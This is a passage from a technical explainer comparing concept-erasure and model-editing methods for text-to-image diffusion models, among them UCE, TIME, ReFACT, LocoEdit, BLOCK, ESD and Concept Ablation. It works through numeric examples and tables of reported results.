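TIME with λ = 1 gives a matrix with columns (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The gap between the target and the old output is (−1, 1). Since c has length one, its output moves by 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 of the gap, to (0.5, 0.5). The neighbour has a dot product of 0.6 with c, so its output moves by 0.6/2 = 0.3 of the gap, to (0.3, 1.1). The edit therefore only half erases the concept, and it also changes the neighbour's output.

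For UCE with p in the preservation set, the matrix C = ccᵀ + ppᵀ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), so the update direction C⁻¹c is (1, −0.75). This direction is perpendicular to p, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The edited weight matrix has columns (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.25), so it sends c exactly to the anchor's old output, (0, 1), and leaves p's output unchanged.

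But the anchor was on neither list, and its output moves from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). If c stands for an artist's name and the anchor for "art", the artist's name now gives generic art, but a prompt for "art" gives something much closer to the artist's work. TIME's update direction, c, happens to be perpendicular to the anchor, so TIME left the anchor's output unchanged. UCE turns the direction away from p, which also turns it towards the anchor's axis.

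An obvious remedy is to add the anchor to the preservation set. In two dimensions, however, no matrix can satisfy all three requirements, and the least-squares solution compromises on each of them:

| Concept | Before | TIME, λ = 1 | UCE, preserving p | UCE, preserving p and the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept c | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Neighbour p | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) |
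| Anchor | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.24, 0.76) |

With the anchor on the list, the neighbour ends up exactly where TIME had put it.

The example exaggerates the danger because it has only two dimensions, so almost any third embedding must overlap with the update direction. With 768 dimensions, embeddings have more room to avoid that overlap. When Gandikota and colleagues erased single objects without any preservation set, a classifier still recognised the other objects in their test about as often as before. Even so, UCE's objective has no term for a concept missing from the list. Such a concept stays intact only if its embedding happens to overlap little with the update direction, so the user has to remember to list every concept that matters, including the anchor.

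### The term that later papers write out

UCE's solution requires the inverse of C, which exists only if the listed embeddings span all the dimensions. In the example, c and p span the plane, so C has an inverse. But embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, and a list of a few dozen names spans at most a few dozen of them, so C has no inverse.

Gandikota and colleagues solve this problem in their appendix by adding 768 artificial entries to the preservation set, one along each coordinate axis. Preserving the output for the j-th axis means preserving the j-th column of the matrix, so the added terms sum to the squared change to the whole matrix, which is TIME's penalty. If the preservation set contains no other concepts and the artificial entries have weight λ, UCE's formula becomes TIME's.

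Later papers write this penalty into the objective itself. Both *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, give UCE's objective as

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ₁Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖² + λ₂‖W − W_old‖².

The formula for the change W − W_old stays the same, except that C is now Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + λ₁Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ + λ₂I. λ₁ sets how much a preserved concept counts relative to an edited one, and λ₂ sets the strength of the uniform penalty. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses 0.1 for both, while Novello and Tonello use 1 for both in their own method, which builds on UCE. The same lists can therefore produce different edits in different papers.

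Any positive λ₂ guarantees that the inverse exists and the solution is unique. It also partly protects unlisted concepts, but makes the listed ones land farther from their targets. In the worked example with only p preserved, setting λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1 moves the anchor to (0.56, 0.44), a smaller shift than the earlier one to (0.75, 0.25). But p now moves to (0.53, 0.87), and the erased concept only reaches (0.13, 0.87), short of its target.

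With the penalty included, UCE usually leaves some error on the preserved concepts because the embeddings of real phrases tend to overlap. This error can add up when an edit covers many concepts. Li and colleagues offer a proof that some error always remains, but the result is too strong as stated. If p in the example were (0, 1), perpendicular to c, it would stay exactly in place for every λ₂. Their own method avoids the error by allowing only changes that have no effect on the preserved concepts.

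Novello and Tonello object instead that the penalty spreads tiny changes across the whole matrix because it squares each change. Changing one entry by 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while changing 100 entries by 0.01 each adds only 0.01 in total. They add a penalty on the absolute size of the changes, which sets most of them to zero and concentrates the edit in the remaining entries.

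## Where in the model should the edit be made?

TIME and UCE change the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer, because text enters the image network through those layers. In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, that network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it. Other researchers first tried to locate the part of the model responsible for a style or an object, and then edited only that part. If a concept has a definite location, a small edit there should remove it with less effect on the rest of the model's output.

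### Corrupting the prompt and restoring one layer

Causal tracing comes from work on language models, where Meng and colleagues used it to choose which layers to edit. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt such as "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", they ran the model in three ways:

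1. In the clean run, the model works normally and the program records the output of each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the output of one layer with its recorded clean output.

If the style returns, that layer's output is enough to produce it. Basu and colleagues judged whether it had returned by the CLIP score between the picture and the original caption, with a cut-off based on human ratings. They tested the 70 layers of the U-Net, restoring the chosen layer at each denoising step. They also tested the text encoder, whose 12 blocks each contain a self-attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

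In the U-Net, many layers could restore the picture, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while cross-attention in the middle block restored only actions. Most other cross-attention layers had little effect. In the text encoder, a single state restored all four attributes. This state was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, here "Gogh".

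The U-Net result is hard to interpret. Restoring one cross-attention layer leaves all the others working from the noisy embedding, so a weak effect doesn't show that cross-attention is unimportant. Tracing can also overstate the importance of self-attention and residual layers, because their recorded outputs already contain parts of the clean picture, and copying them back at each step supplies that content directly. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire text embedding, restoring certain layers still brought back nearly the original picture. Causal tracing therefore finds where information passes through the network, which may not be where the network stores it.

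### Diff-QuickFix: one matrix in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues based an edit, Diff-QuickFix, on the result for the text encoder. It changes only the output matrix W_out of the first self-attention layer, which transforms the result of the attention step. The edit uses pairs of captions, one naming the concept and one naming its replacement. For each pair, the vector k is the input to W_out at the last token of the subject in the first caption, and the target v* is the old W_out's output for the second. The new matrix minimizes TIME's objective with k in place of the text embedding, so the solution has the same form. The edit takes less than a second.

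Basu and colleagues tested the location by applying the same edit to each of the other 11 self-attention layers. The edited models still generated the concept, whereas editing the first layer lowered the CLIP score for removed styles and objects. Editing the first layer also corrected outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States. The CLIP score with the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the new answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

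This is a fair comparison of layers because every edit changed one matrix of the same kind. However, it covers only self-attention layers and one way of choosing the target.

### ReFACT: a later layer of the same encoder

*ReFACT* edits the same text encoder successfully in places where causal tracing found nothing. It changes the second matrix of an MLP, using the rank-one formula from work on rewriting GANs. The key is the average vector for the last subject token over several prompts, and the matrix C comes from Wikipedia text.

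An optimization finds the new value v*. To make "The President of the United States" produce Joe Biden, it optimizes a vector to bring the encoder's final output for that phrase close to its output for "Joe Biden" and away from its outputs for "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions. It compares outputs at the end-of-text token, the only token whose output can depend on every word in the prompt. An edit takes up to two minutes and changes 0.24% of the model's parameters.

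The researchers chose the layer by trying edits on validation examples. Layer 9 worked best for the TIME test set and layer 7 for RoAD, their own set of 100 edits to people's roles and the appearance of things. The results compare with their own runs of TIME as follows:

| Test set and method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME test set, TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
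| TIME test set, ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| RoAD, TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| RoAD, ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

The comparison on RoAD is less informative because TIME is designed for prompt pairs that share words, and most RoAD edits don't fit that format. When an edit added glasses to a celebrity, ReFACT sometimes changed the whole face, while TIME kept the person recognizable.

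ReFACT's success at layers 7 and 9 conflicts with the idea that the first self-attention layer is the only useful place to edit. The difference may come from how each method sets its target. Diff-QuickFix uses one layer's original output for another caption as the target, without accounting for what later layers do with it. ReFACT searches for a vector that gives the right result after all the later layers, so it can compensate for their effects.

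The best layer to edit also depends on the subject. When ReFACT edited facial expressions such as anger and surprise, editing lower layers had more effect than editing higher ones.

Evidence from language models also suggests caution about using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) measured how well tracing results predict an edit's success. After accounting for the choice of layer, tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success.

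### LocoEdit: a few cross-attention layers

Causal tracing was also less useful for newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated it on SD-XL, a larger Stable Diffusion model with two CLIP text encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5 as its text encoder. Neither model had a single causal state in the text encoder, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect.

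LocoGen replaces tracing with a more direct test. It gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers the embedding of a neutral prompt, such as "a painting", and gives all the others the full prompt with the artist's name. If the style disappears, those layers control it. LocoGen repeats this test across the network, looking for the smallest group of adjacent layers that removes the style.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. The locations were the same in OpenJourney, a version of the model fine-tuned on images generated by Midjourney, so they probably depend more on the architecture than on later training. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Five people compared pictures made with and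 without the swap and confirmed that the attribute had changed in 92.6% of cases.

LocoEdit then applies a closed-form edit to the key and value matrices in only those layers. It uses the same objective as TIME, mapping the last subject token of the original prompt to that of the neutral prompt. Basu and colleagues report that this works better than updating every layer. Style edits had the largest effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and a smaller effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL.

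DeepFloyd was an exception. Its controlling layers varied with the prompt, beginning at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" but at layer 12 for "The President of the United States". The closed-form edit also failed on DeepFloyd. In CLIP, the last word of a name can carry information about the whole name. DeepFloyd uses T5, where every token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before. Other words in the prompt therefore also carry information about the artist, which remains after an edit to one token.

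The more recent *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) edits similar parts of SD-XL, fine-tuning a single cross-attention block for each concept. It selects the block using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a layer's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. The method builds on an earlier analysis of SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SD-XL. That analysis linked one block in the shrinking half of the U-Net to composition and another in the enlarging half to colour and style. If LocoGen numbers layers in the order the network applies them, its object layers fall in the composition block and its style layers in the colour and style block.

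### What the locations have in common

| Method | How the location was chosen | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| TIME and UCE | By design, as the point where text enters | Key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer |
| Diff-QuickFix | Causal tracing | Output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer |
| ReFACT | Trial edits on validation examples | An MLP matrix in layer 7 or 9 of the text encoder |
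| LocoEdit | Swapping prompts in a few layers | Key and value matrices in those layers |

Causal tracing suggested that cross-attention layers matter little, yet LocoGen could remove a style by changing the input to two of them. Both results can be true because a layer can be necessary for a style without being sufficient to restore it. Causal tracing tests sufficiency by restoring a layer and checking whether the style returns, while LocoGen tests necessity by withholding the artist's name from layers and checking whether the style remains.

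The main disagreement is about the text encoder, where tracing points to one early layer but ReFACT edits much later ones. The most plausible explanation is that edits can redirect the path from a name to a picture at several points. These edits can succeed without targeting the weights that produce Van Gogh's brushstrokes, so their success is weak evidence about where the model stores his style.

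The location of an edit affects what else changes and how easily someone can undo the edit. An edit inside the text encoder alters the embedding that every cross-attention layer receives, whereas LocoEdit leaves most layers with their original keys and values. Stable Diffusion 1 uses a text encoder that OpenAI published separately, so a user can undo an edit to the encoder by replacing it with the original.

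### Transformers without separate cross-attention

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer, which divides the latent into patches and processes them as tokens alongside the text. In joint attention, text and image tokens both produce queries, keys and values, and every token can attend to all the others. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes the main building block of these models, which has separate projection matrices for text and images.

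A closed-form edit can still change the text matrices in a joint-attention transformer, but its mathematics fits less well than in a U-Net. In a U-Net, the text vector c stays fixed, so one equation, Wc = v*, covers every layer and step. In a joint-attention transformer, each block updates the text vectors using the image. After the first block, the vector for "Gogh" depends on the seed, the denoising step and the unfinished picture, so no single c represents it.

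Some blocks in Flux, and all the main blocks of newer models such as Z-Image, also use the same matrices for text and images. Editing a shared matrix changes how the model processes both. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that applying existing fine-tuning methods directly to such models made them produce noise.

The text encoders have changed too. Flux takes its text tokens from T5, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines tokens from CLIP and T5. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained classifiers on the text tokens of named objects in the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The classifiers were accurate on the T5 tokens, especially midway through generation, but poor on the CLIP tokens, so an edit to the CLIP side alone would probably miss much of the relevant information.

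T5 also makes it harder to choose a preservation set by embedding similarity. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the entries in T5's vocabulary with vectors closest to that of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". They also argue that UCE and similar methods cannot simply be transferred to Flux, because Flux has no separate cross-attention layers.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) nevertheless ran UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux as a baseline in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. They say they used the same setup for every model, editing the key and value matrices in "all cross-attention layers". These models have no cross-attention layers in the strict sense, so the phrase presumably refers to the matrices that process text in joint attention. The target was the empty token, so their baseline is moderation rather than erasure towards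 a broader category.

LocoEdit needed a larger change because its search for layers assumes that the text embedding stays fixed. For 100 random COCO captions, Kumar and colleagues zeroed the keys and values in three consecutive layers at a time and measured the drop in CLIP score. They edited the three layers where this lowered the score most, which were layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in Flux.

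This procedure finds the layers that matter most for prompts in general, whereas LocoEdit was meant to find those that matter for a particular artist or object. A poor result for the adapted version is therefore weak evidence against localized editing.

### Finding a concept's blocks in a transformer

A search for a specific concept is possible in these models. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much each text token contributes to the image tokens in every block. For text token j and image token i, the contribution is

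‖Σ_h a_h v_h W_h‖,

where the sum runs over the block's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step). In head h, a_h is the attention weight that i gives to j, v_h is the value of j, and W_h is the head's output matrix. A token thus scores highly only if the image attends to it and its value has a large effect. Zarei and colleagues averaged the scores over image tokens, prompts and seeds, and selected the blocks with the highest totals.

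A test of the selected blocks in Flux replaced their text vectors from a prompt containing the concept with those from a neutral prompt. Copyrighted characters, places and celebrities disappeared from the pictures much more readily than animals, so information about animals is probably spread over more blocks.

The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, a transformer that still has cross-attention, changing the input to 4 of the 28 blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12. The method of Zarei and colleagues chose good blocks, but not the best ones. When they tried every window of six adjacent blocks, the best one lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232, compared with 0.0194 for the six blocks their method chose.

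They also tested whether localization improves removal, using fine-tuning rather than a formula. Training 5 blocks of PixArt-α removed styles about as well as training all 28, preserved other concepts better and used about 30% less memory. This supports smaller edits, but part of the benefit could come from changing fewer weights, wherever they are. A comparison with five randomly chosen blocks would separate the effect of location from the effect of changing fewer weights.

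*SPEED* edits only the values, and an experiment on transformers gives some support for that choice. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) swapped keys and values between prompts in joint attention, and swapping the values changed the subject of the picture much more than swapping the keys did.

### BLOCK: replacing the layer where text enters

Joint attention changes the text vectors from block to block, but they are still independent of the picture when they enter the transformer. Kumar and colleagues make their edit at that point with BLOCK (Bottleneck-Layer-Oriented-Concept-Knockout), which changes the linear layer that converts the text encoder's output to the size the generator uses. All the text tokens pass through this layer.

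BLOCK replaces the layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates it but represents each token by a few active features. For an input vector x, the transcoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) and ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec.

W_enc and b_enc turn x into a list of features 16 times as long as x. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has its own column in W_dec. The output ŷ is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the constant b_dec.

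Training makes ŷ match the output of the original layer. It needs only prompts, the text encoder and that layer, so it never runs the image generator. Kumar and colleagues used 17,600 prompts that combined 20 objects with 10 styles or no style. Two further terms in the training objective encourage the transcoder to use more of its features. After a style was removed from Infinity-2B, a smaller generator of a different type, a classifier recognized 90.3% of objects with the full objective but 59.9% without these two terms.

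To remove a concept, BLOCK passes its name through the encoder and notes which features are active. It does the same for the empty token, which also has 32 active features, and pairs the two sets. If feature i of the concept has strength zᵢ, and its partner j has strength zⱼ for the empty token, BLOCK replaces column i of W_dec with

(zⱼ / zᵢ) × column j.

A tiny constant added to zᵢ prevents division by zero. Suppose a concept has two active features, with strengths 2 and 4, and their partners have strengths 1 and 3 for the empty token. The edit replaces the first feature's column with half of its partner's column, and the second's with three quarters of its partner's. When the concept's name appears, the output is 2 × ½ = 1 times the first partner's column plus 4 × ¾ = 3 times the second's, exactly the same as for the empty token.

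The calculation is exact only when the features have the strengths that BLOCK measured. In another prompt, the same name may activate slightly different features, or the same ones more strongly. The rule also redirects every feature that is active for the concept, so it changes any other concepts that share those features. BLOCK therefore depends on how well the transcoder separates concepts. When Kumar and colleagues trained a transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on only five of the ten styles, BLOCK removed the other five less reliably.

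In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, text also enters by a second path. An MLP processes a single vector that summarizes the whole prompt, and its output adjusts layers throughout the transformer. Kumar and colleagues had to replace this MLP with a transcoder as well, which took another 330,000 training examples.

BLOCK is only partly a closed-form method. A formula removes each concept in about a second or less, but the transcoders must first be trained with gradients. This training is done once per model and took about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 90 for Flux. The transcoders also add about half a second to the generation of each image, whereas UCE adds no time.

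Kumar and colleagues call the replacement non-removable because deleting the transcoder would cut the generator off from the text. But the original versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are already public, so a user can copy the original layers back.

In most of the reported tests, BLOCK achieved better removal than UCE and LocoEdit, but it differs from them in both where and how it edits the model. The layer where text enters is linear, and its input doesn't depend on the picture, so UCE's formula could be applied there directly. In a U-Net, UCE's edit to all the cross-attention layers is already equivalent to one matrix at that point. Comparing BLOCK with a UCE edit at the text-entry layer would show how much of BLOCK's advantage comes from the transcoder and how much from the location.

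## How does editing differ from fine-tuning and from removing training data?

Many methods, including BLOCK, fall between closed-form editing and fine-tuning, because the distinction involves three separate choices: how to specify the goal, which weights can change, and how to find their new values.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on a new set of captioned pictures, and its output moves towards the distribution of those pictures, including features nobody meant to teach. If every green dog in the examples stands on a lawn, the model may learn to add lawns. Editing instead uses a rule that defines the output for one input in terms of another, such as giving "Kelly McKernan" the keys and values of "art". No set of pictures has to match the rule. In the 2020 work on GANs, edits could make trees grow from church towers, which no collection of church photographs would teach.

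A method may change anything from a single direction in one matrix to the whole network. This choice doesn't determine the others, such as whether to use gradient steps. Zarei and colleagues, for example, used gradient steps but trained only 5 of a model's 28 blocks.

A formula can give the new weights only when the goal is simple enough. UCE sets target outputs for one matrix at a time, so its objective is a sum of squares with an exact solution. A goal about the model's final noise prediction has no such solution, because the prediction depends on the weights through many nonlinear layers. Methods with that kind of goal need gradient steps even if they start from a rule.

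### ESD: guidance in reverse

ESD starts from a rule about probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates a picture x, and P(c|x) the probability that the concept c describes that picture. Gandikota and colleagues aim for a new model with

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η.

Pictures that fit the concept become rarer, and a larger η makes them rarer still. Bayes' rule gives P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

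log P_new(x) = log P(x) − η[log P(x|c) − log P(x)] + constant.

A diffusion model doesn't compute these probabilities. However, the noise it predicts for a noisy picture x_t is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, with the sign reversed. Taking the gradient of both sides therefore replaces each log-probability with a noise prediction:

target = ε(x_t) − η[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)].

Here ε(x_t) is the original model's prediction for the empty prompt, and ε(x_t, c) is its prediction for a prompt that names the concept. The term in brackets is the direction the concept's name pushes the picture. The formula is classifier-free guidance with the negative number −η in place of α.

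Suppose that at one point in the latent the original model predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for an artist's name. With η = 1, the target for the artist's name is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Guidance then amplifies this change when the edited model generates a picture. If the empty-prompt prediction stays at 0.2 and α is 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5(−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 in the original model.

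If η were 0, the target would be the empty-prompt prediction, which is the goal of moderation applied to the model's final output, and the artist's name would have no effect. Any positive η makes the name steer the picture away from the style.

Training needs the concept's name but no existing pictures of it. At each step, the model being trained generates a partly finished picture of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture twice, with and without the name, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. It then adjusts the weights of the model being trained to bring that model's prediction for the name closer to the target.

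Gandikota and colleagues describe two variants, ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains the rest of the U-Net. When the model generated similar cars from different prompts, cross-attention contributed to the car only if the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed either way. They therefore recommend ESD-x for an artist's style, which should disappear when a prompt names the artist, and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When they used ESD-u on Van Gogh, it also removed aspects of his style from pictures in the styles of other artists.

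### Concept Ablation: training a phrase to match its anchor

Concept Ablation moves a model's output for a phrase towards its output for a replacement phrase, instead of away from the concept. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed Grumpy Cat, an individual cat, by training Stable Diffusion to respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it does to "cat".

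They asked ChatGPT for 200 prompts containing "cat" and used the unedited model to generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. For an artist's style, they started with general painting prompts and added "in the style of" and the artist's name.

In the model-based version of the method, the program adds noise to one of the generated pictures, which gives x_t, and minimizes

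‖ε(x_t, c_a) − ε(x_t, c)‖,

where c_a is the anchor prompt, about a cat, and c is the matching prompt about Grumpy Cat. The program treats the first prediction as fixed at each step, so training moves "Grumpy Cat" towards "cat" and not the other way round. Kumari and colleagues also continue ordinary training on the anchor prompts and their pictures. Without this, the change could damage ordinary cats, since "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat".

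The noise-based version is ordinary fine-tuning on deliberately wrong captions. It pairs each picture of an ordinary cat with the prompt for Grumpy Cat. It took longer to work than the model-based version and preserved related concepts less well. Kumari and colleagues also tried the most obvious approach, increasing the model's training error on pictures of the unwanted concept, but it did worse on related concepts.

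They tried training three sets of weights: the key and value matrices, the text embeddings, or the whole U-Net. Training the key and value matrices preserved related concepts slightly less well but made the removal more robust to small spelling mistakes in prompts.

| Method | What states the goal | Weights that change | How the program finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Captioned pictures | Often all | Gradient steps |
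| Concept Ablation, noise-based | Generated pictures with swapped captions | Keys and values, text embeddings, or the whole U-Net | Gradient steps |
| Concept Ablation, model-based | Rule: match the anchor's noise prediction | The same options | Gradient steps |
| ESD | Rule: move away from the concept | Cross-attention, or the rest of the U-Net | Gradient steps |
| UCE | Rule: match the target's keys and values | Keys and values | Formula |

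UCE's erasure and the model-based version of Concept Ablation can use the same anchor and change the same matrices. They differ mainly in where they compare the phrase with its anchor. UCE compares the outputs of each matrix, while Concept Ablation compares the final noise predictions. Concept Ablation's gradient steps thus allow a goal closer to the finished picture, but they take longer.

ESD and Concept Ablation use the same kind of gradient training that produced the model, but neither trains it to reproduce the original training data. ESD-x therefore counts as model editing. ESD-u fits the definition less well because it trains most of the U-Net.

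### Running times

In tests by Kumar and colleagues on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE took 5 seconds to set up and then half a second per concept. On Flux, it needed 10 GB of memory beyond what the model uses. LocoEdit also took half a second per concept, but its search for layers took 400 seconds on Flux and 300 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Kumar and colleagues trained their transcoders on A100 graphics processors with 40 GB of memory, but they don't specify the hardware for the UCE timings.

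These times are for removal, with the empty token as the target. Debiasing with UCE takes longer because it involves generating test images over repeated rounds.

ESD needs 1,000 gradient steps, each on one picture. Every step partly generates the picture and makes several noise predictions. The ESD paper gives no running time in minutes. Kumari and colleagues report about five minutes per concept, which probably covers only the training, since generating 1,000 pictures on one processor would normally take longer.

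On the UCE code page, Gandikota and colleagues say that edits to Flux and SD-XL take under a second, and they describe support for these models as experimental. In June 2025, *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank* (2025) described UCE as not directly applicable to video models. That December, UCE's lead author, Gandikota (2025), announced that it now works on them and takes one second, compared with over 30 minutes for standard fine-tuning. His announcement does not identify the video model or hardware, or include any removal results. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2025) presents a different closed-form erasure method for both image and video generators.

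Methods also differ in how easily they transfer to other models. ESD's target is a noise prediction, so in this form it applies only to diffusion models. UCE's formula needs only a matrix that acts on text, so Kumar and colleagues could run it on Infinity, which generates a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text.

### Do edits generalize better?

Some researchers see an advantage in editing besides speed. Training on examples constrains a model only on inputs like those examples, whereas changing the mechanism behind a feature should change that feature wherever it appears. David Bau, who co-authored the GAN rewriting, ESD and UCE papers, has illustrated this in talks with an example about lamps.

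His group wanted pictures of normal bedrooms with the lamps off, but could not get them from text-to-image models by rewording the prompt. In an informal trial with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, only one of three prompts came close, and its result darkened the whole room. Captions probably rarely mention lamps that are off, so the models had little chance to learn what those words describe. The researchers instead used a GAN that generated bedrooms, found a unit that controlled the lamps' brightness, and set it to the level they wanted.

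The unit only partly controlled the lighting. Light reflected from the walls did not change with the lamps, and the researchers found about 20 other units that controlled subtler lighting effects. In rooms with two lamps, both changed together, and they found no unit for just one of them. They set the unit's activity while the GAN was running, rather than changing its weights.

The example shows that a model may be able to produce something that no prompt makes it produce. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned the same GAN for comparison, so the example doesn't show that editing generalizes better than fine-tuning. The argument also assumes that the researchers have found the right mechanism. An edit such as UCE's changes the link between an artist's name and a style, so at best it generalizes to other prompts containing that name.

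A direct comparison on language models weakens the argument. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained a model with 6 billion parameters on 10,000 false statements, such as "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo". Plain fine-tuning did badly. They then trained the model to predict only the new answer, not the words of the question before it, and added facts that should stay the same to the training data. They also trained on reworded versions of each prompt, as most specialized editors already do.

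Each fine-tuning row in the table adds one change to the row above. The overall score is the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompts, on paraphrases, and on neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

| Method | Overall score | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.8 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Training on the answer only | 54.3 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Adding altered wordings | 63.7 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
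| Adding unrelated facts | 86.5 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The final version of fine-tuning generalized to paraphrases better than MEMIT and preserved neighbouring facts almost as well. Most of the improvement in preservation came from adding unrelated facts to the training data. These facts serve the same purpose as UCE's preservation set. The fine-tuning baseline in the 2020 GAN comparison apparently lacked such protection.

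Specialized editors still had some advantages over fine-tuning. For single edits on the same kind of statement, ROME scored 89.2 and fine-tuning 83.1, and ROME also did better on paraphrases. Fine-tuning on all 10,000 statements took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs. It also made the model's writing much more repetitive, lowering a fluency measure from 622 to 352, while MEMIT kept it at 620. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data restored fluency to 609 and lowered the overall score only to 84.8.

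When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only three of the layers that MEMIT edits, the overall score rose to 91.1. That run also changed the weights directly instead of training small added matrices, but in a separate test on a smaller model this difference accounted for only 1.5 points. Limiting which layers change can therefore help even in fine-tuning.

These results all concern facts in text, and nobody has shown that they carry over to images. But they do show that comparing a formula with plain fine-tuning is a poor test of whether the formula generalizes better. A fairer test for images would fine-tune the same matrices that UCE edits, with the same preservation set.

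### Training without the unwanted pictures

Instead of editing a model, a developer can remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and train again from the start. This takes much more computation, and the new model can still produce unwanted pictures. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit pictures from its training data, and training took 150,000 hours of processor time. On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 images with exposed body parts from the new model, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

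The comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because version 2.0 also uses a different text encoder. Gandikota and colleagues point out that the expense of training makes it hard to test which change in the data caused which change in the model. Users also reported that filtering may have lowered the quality of other pictures.

Filtering also cannot change a model that has already been trained. On the UCE project page, Gandikota and colleagues recommend editing in addition to filtering, because some artists' styles may remain in a model after developers remove those artists' work from the training data.

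### Attribution decay

A study from MIT supports that concern. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested how much a generated picture changes if the model never saw a particular image, person or artist. Retraining a model for each case would take too much computation, so they built ensembles of diffusion models from which they could remove any of these without retraining.

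Each component of an ensemble trains separately on part of the data, and the program averages the components' predictions to generate a picture. Suppose there are four components and each artist's work goes into exactly two. Six pairs are possible, so six artists can each have a different pair. To remove the artist whose work went into components 1 and 2, the program switches off both and averages the predictions of components 3 and 4. Every other artist's work went into at least one of the remaining two, because nobody else has the pair 1 and 2. If each artist's work goes into half of the components, the number of artists the scheme can handle grows exponentially with the number of components.

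For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford kept the starting noise the same, removed one item at a time, and recorded the largest change that any removal caused. They did this with 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The largest change tended to be smaller in ensembles trained on more images, a trend they call attribution decay. It appeared both when they compared pixels and when they compared OpenCLIP's descriptions of the pictures, though the relationship was looser for the descriptions.

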